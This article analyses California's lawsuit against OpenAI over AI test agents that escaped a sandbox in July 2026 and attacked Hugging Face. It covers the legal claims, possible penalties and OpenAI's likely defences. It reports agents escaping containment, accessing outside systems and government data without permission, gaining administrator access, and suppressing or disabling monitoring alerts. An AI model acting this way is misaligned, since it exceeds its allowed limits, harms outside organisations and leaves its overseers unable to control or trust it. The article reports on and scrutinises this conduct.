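In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Agents running on the models escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI initially said the agents thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises allegations that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the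 agents were its own.

California alleges that this was one of many failures. It claims that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The company also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls these "80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK points out that these are cases that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

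### The statements California calls misleading

The California Attorney General's Office describes four assurances that OpenAI allegedly gave the public in the introduction to its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. All four are about the company's practices at the time, not its plans.

| Assurance, as California describes it | Facts alleged against it |
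|---|---|
| OpenAI used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| It tested models in environments strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage | Agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI and others later found similar attacks |
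| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |

These are the state's paraphrases, and the introduction doesn't identify where or when OpenAI published the originals. Testing the allegations would start with finding the original pages, because the exact wording could decide the case. For example, if OpenAI monitored most of its models but left one agent unwatched for an afternoon, it could truthfully say "We monitor our models" but not "We monitor every agent at all times."

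The dates matter too. The alleged intrusion in June would be weaker evidence against a May statement that OpenAI's test environments were secure than against the same statement repeated in July. California also needs to show when OpenAI learned of each escape. The complaint says OpenAI and others identified some incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and an incident discovered in September doesn't show what the company knew in June.

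The claim about monitoring looks the most open to challenge. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California also cites a later disclosure. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither admission proves that an earlier statement was false, but both would make the word "robust" harder to defend.

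After the attack, OpenAI promised to test agents in "more isolated" environments and to spend "significantly more" on stepping in quickly when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times. These promises would be difficult to enforce because almost any improvement would satisfy them.

### Whether the case relies on a safety framework or a pledge

Neither the complaint's caption nor its introduction mentions OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, SB 53, the White House pledges or the Seoul commitments. The caption cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisance, both much older than the AI industry. In the introduction, California accuses OpenAI of breaking "its own internal policies" but doesn't name them. Because an internal policy isn't a published commitment, breaking one doesn't by itself mislead anybody, but it can be evidence against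 a public claim that the company had proper safeguards.

The claims that Reuters and the Associated Press describe concern consumer protection and nuisance, not a breach of the state's AI law, SB 53. California could still use SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on a violation of another statute, even one that the caption doesn't name. It could also amend the complaint.

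If the case continues without relying on the framework, California avoids an argument over the framework's wording. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and didn't require the missing protections. OpenAI would find it much harder to give that answer to the charge that agents escaped from an environment it had described as secure.

California could win without establishing that OpenAI had broken a published commitment. Such a win wouldn't settle whether the framework required safeguards before OpenAI could continue developing such a capable model, as Nathan Calvin argues, or whether a state can enforce a White House pledge.

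California could also try to enforce the safety conditions of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Bonta could ask what the safety committee knew about the tests and what it did. If the committee never discussed them, that might matter more under the restructuring agreement than in a consumer case.

### The two claims

The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent", and a practice needs to meet only one of the three descriptions to violate it. Public nuisance is a separate claim. Of all these claims, only one of fraudulent practice requires a misleading statement.

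| Claim | What California must show | Does it need a misleading statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practice | OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public | Yes |
| Unlawful practice | OpenAI broke some other law | No |
| Unfair practice | Under one common test, the harm outweighed the benefits | No |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares | No |

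"Fraudulent" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. As with the FTC's test, the state doesn't have to prove intent, so an honest mistake about the strength of a test environment could count as fraudulent.

The unlawful route could be difficult for California because hacking laws usually require someone to have acted knowingly. The state alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission, but nobody at OpenAI is accused of telling the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing deliberately would probably have committed a crime.

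To win its nuisance claim, California must show that the problem affects a community or a considerable number of people. The main victim in July was a single company, but the state argues that OpenAI's tests threaten anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Because the claim is partly about attacks that haven't happened, the court would have to judge how likely they are.

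Courts have ruled both for and against California when it has applied nuisance law to products. In 2017 an appeal court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 a judge rejected a case against opioid manufacturers because the evidence didn't link their marketing to improper prescriptions. In both cases, the alleged harm depended partly on what the companies had told buyers. California's theory against OpenAI is more direct, since the agents would have attacked Hugging Face regardless of what OpenAI's website said.

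### What California wants from the court

California wants an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, so the older laws may give the state more control over how OpenAI operates.

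How much an injunction would control OpenAI's conduct depends on its wording. If the judge ordered OpenAI to "test its models safely", the two sides would soon be back in court arguing about what "safely" meant. An order to record every connection that a test agent makes to the internet, and to keep the records for two years, would be much easier to check. A company that intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can face a further penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and a continuing violation counts again each day. The maximum for one violation lasting a year is about $2.2 million, so OpenAI would probably worry more about being held in contempt of court.

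The state also wants OpenAI to return any money or property it acquired through unfair competition and to surrender its profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits are difficult to calculate because OpenAI didn't earn anything by attacking Hugging Face. California might argue that the company saved money by skipping safeguards or won customers with misleading assurances, but the state would need evidence of how much OpenAI gained.

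The complaint's title refers to civil penalties and "equitable relief", which usually means court orders and the return of money, although NPR describes the money California wants as damages. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case to recover its losses.

Finally, California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. There are two named defendants: OpenAI Group PBC, which is the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The complaint also leaves room for up to 100 others whom the state hasn't identified. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what a court would award:

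| What counts as a violation | Number | Total from two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each assurance in the first table | 4 | $20,000 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each misled user, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

A penalty of $400,000 is about four minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. If California could instead prove 80 separate violations of SB 53, the maximum penalty for one company would be $80 million, but losing control of an agent doesn't automatically violate that law.

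How violations should be counted also depends on the claim. In a deception claim, it makes more sense to count the people who received a statement than to count losses of control, because a loss of control that harmed nobody isn't a misleading statement. Counting recipients can produce very large totals. In a Californian case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted misleading communications and set the penalty at $1,250 each. An appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million in 2022, or roughly 240,000 violations. A court could still set the amount per violation far below $2,500, and the constitutional limits on excessive fines make a $5 billion penalty unlikely.

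### OpenAI's response and its likely defences

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its goals or instructions.

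He is right that OpenAI isn't alone. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But a state doesn't usually have to sue every offender at once, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic too. The comparison could also hurt OpenAI, because a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

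OpenAI hadn't set out a full legal defence in these statements. Its lawyers have several arguments available.

OpenAI could argue that its assurances were too general for anyone to rely on. "Appropriate safeguards" is vague enough for this argument to work, but "constant oversight" isn't, if OpenAI used those words. The company could also argue that its monitoring was normal for the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions to the models themselves. This argument might help against the charge of unfairness, but it helps less against the charge of deception, since the public may expect more than the industry norm from a company that calls its monitoring robust.

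OpenAI might also argue that the statements didn't matter to its customers. It has said that the July incident didn't affect customer data, its products' functions or the availability of its services, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report. The people most at risk were outsiders like Hugging Face rather than customers choosing a chatbot. This is probably the best defence to the deception claim, but it doesn't apply to the nuisance claim.

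OpenAI's strongest argument against the nuisance claim is that somebody has to run these tests. A developer can't find out how dangerous a model is at hacking if filters stop it from trying, and safety frameworks depend on that information. A ruling that made such tests too risky could leave everyone less informed. California can reply that it objects to how OpenAI contained the test, not to the test itself. The court would then have to consider what better isolation would have cost and whether it would have worked.

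OpenAI's past warnings could help either side. California notes that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which suggests it knew the danger. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED that a focus of the job was what happens when models can hack through the systems they run on. OpenAI could answer that it never claimed its models were harmless, but its warnings don't correct a claim that it has them under control.

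The Foundation may argue separately that it didn't run the tests or make the statements. If that defense succeeded, it would halve any penalty.

OpenAI can also argue that an injunction is pointless because the company has already fixed the problems. That argument depends on the evidence from after July. The October disclosure about disabled monitoring weakens it, as does a report OpenAI published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

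### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of that month he served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued about seven weeks later.

According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms. California says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and NPR reports that the state also accuses it of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Some of the redactions may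 have been proper, since a company can withhold confidential legal advice. No court has decided whether the response was adequate.

If the state's account is right, OpenAI gave it much less than it gave METR's team, even though the team had no legal power to demand anything. But the team had agreed on its questions with OpenAI in advance and wasn't gathering evidence for a lawsuit. An investigator with legal powers can ask about anything relevant, but the company has more reason to resist.

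If a company refuses a subpoena or sends too little, the state has to ask a court to enforce it, which takes time. Suing gives California stronger tools. It can question employees under oath and demand the original logs, and a judge can punish OpenAI if it withholds evidence it has to produce. OpenAI can still withhold legal advice and ask the judge to keep trade secrets out of public view, so the state may see a lot that the public never does.

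Even a limited response can be valuable. OpenAI told the state about more than 80 losses of control, which NPR reports is more than the company had disclosed publicly. An ninh Thủ đô reports that the complaint puts the public figure at 27. No other report used here confirms that number, but if it is right, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. The state says most of the 80 incidents were still not public two months later. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because some of them may fall outside the framework or still be under review. Checking the promise would require knowing how many incidents qualify and how long OpenAI may take to publish them.

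The lawsuit could make companies less willing to disclose incidents. California's case draws heavily on what OpenAI chose to publish, and when KQED reported on the hack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. If only companies that admit their failures get sued, others will learn not to disclose theirs. Investigations may partly offset this, since the state learned of many of the 80 incidents by demanding information rather than from OpenAI's publications. A court could also encourage disclosure by reducing the penalty for incidents that a company disclosed promptly. But neither helps if a company's failures never attract an investigator's attention, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to report most failures.

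### Where the case stands

The latest news on the case is from 22 November, when Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. A search in early December turned up no formal answer from OpenAI, no motion to dismiss and no ruling. Court filings often don't make the news, so it's worth checking the San Francisco Superior Court's records before relying on this. The copy of the complaint on the attorney general's website has no case number, so a search of those records has to start with the parties' names.
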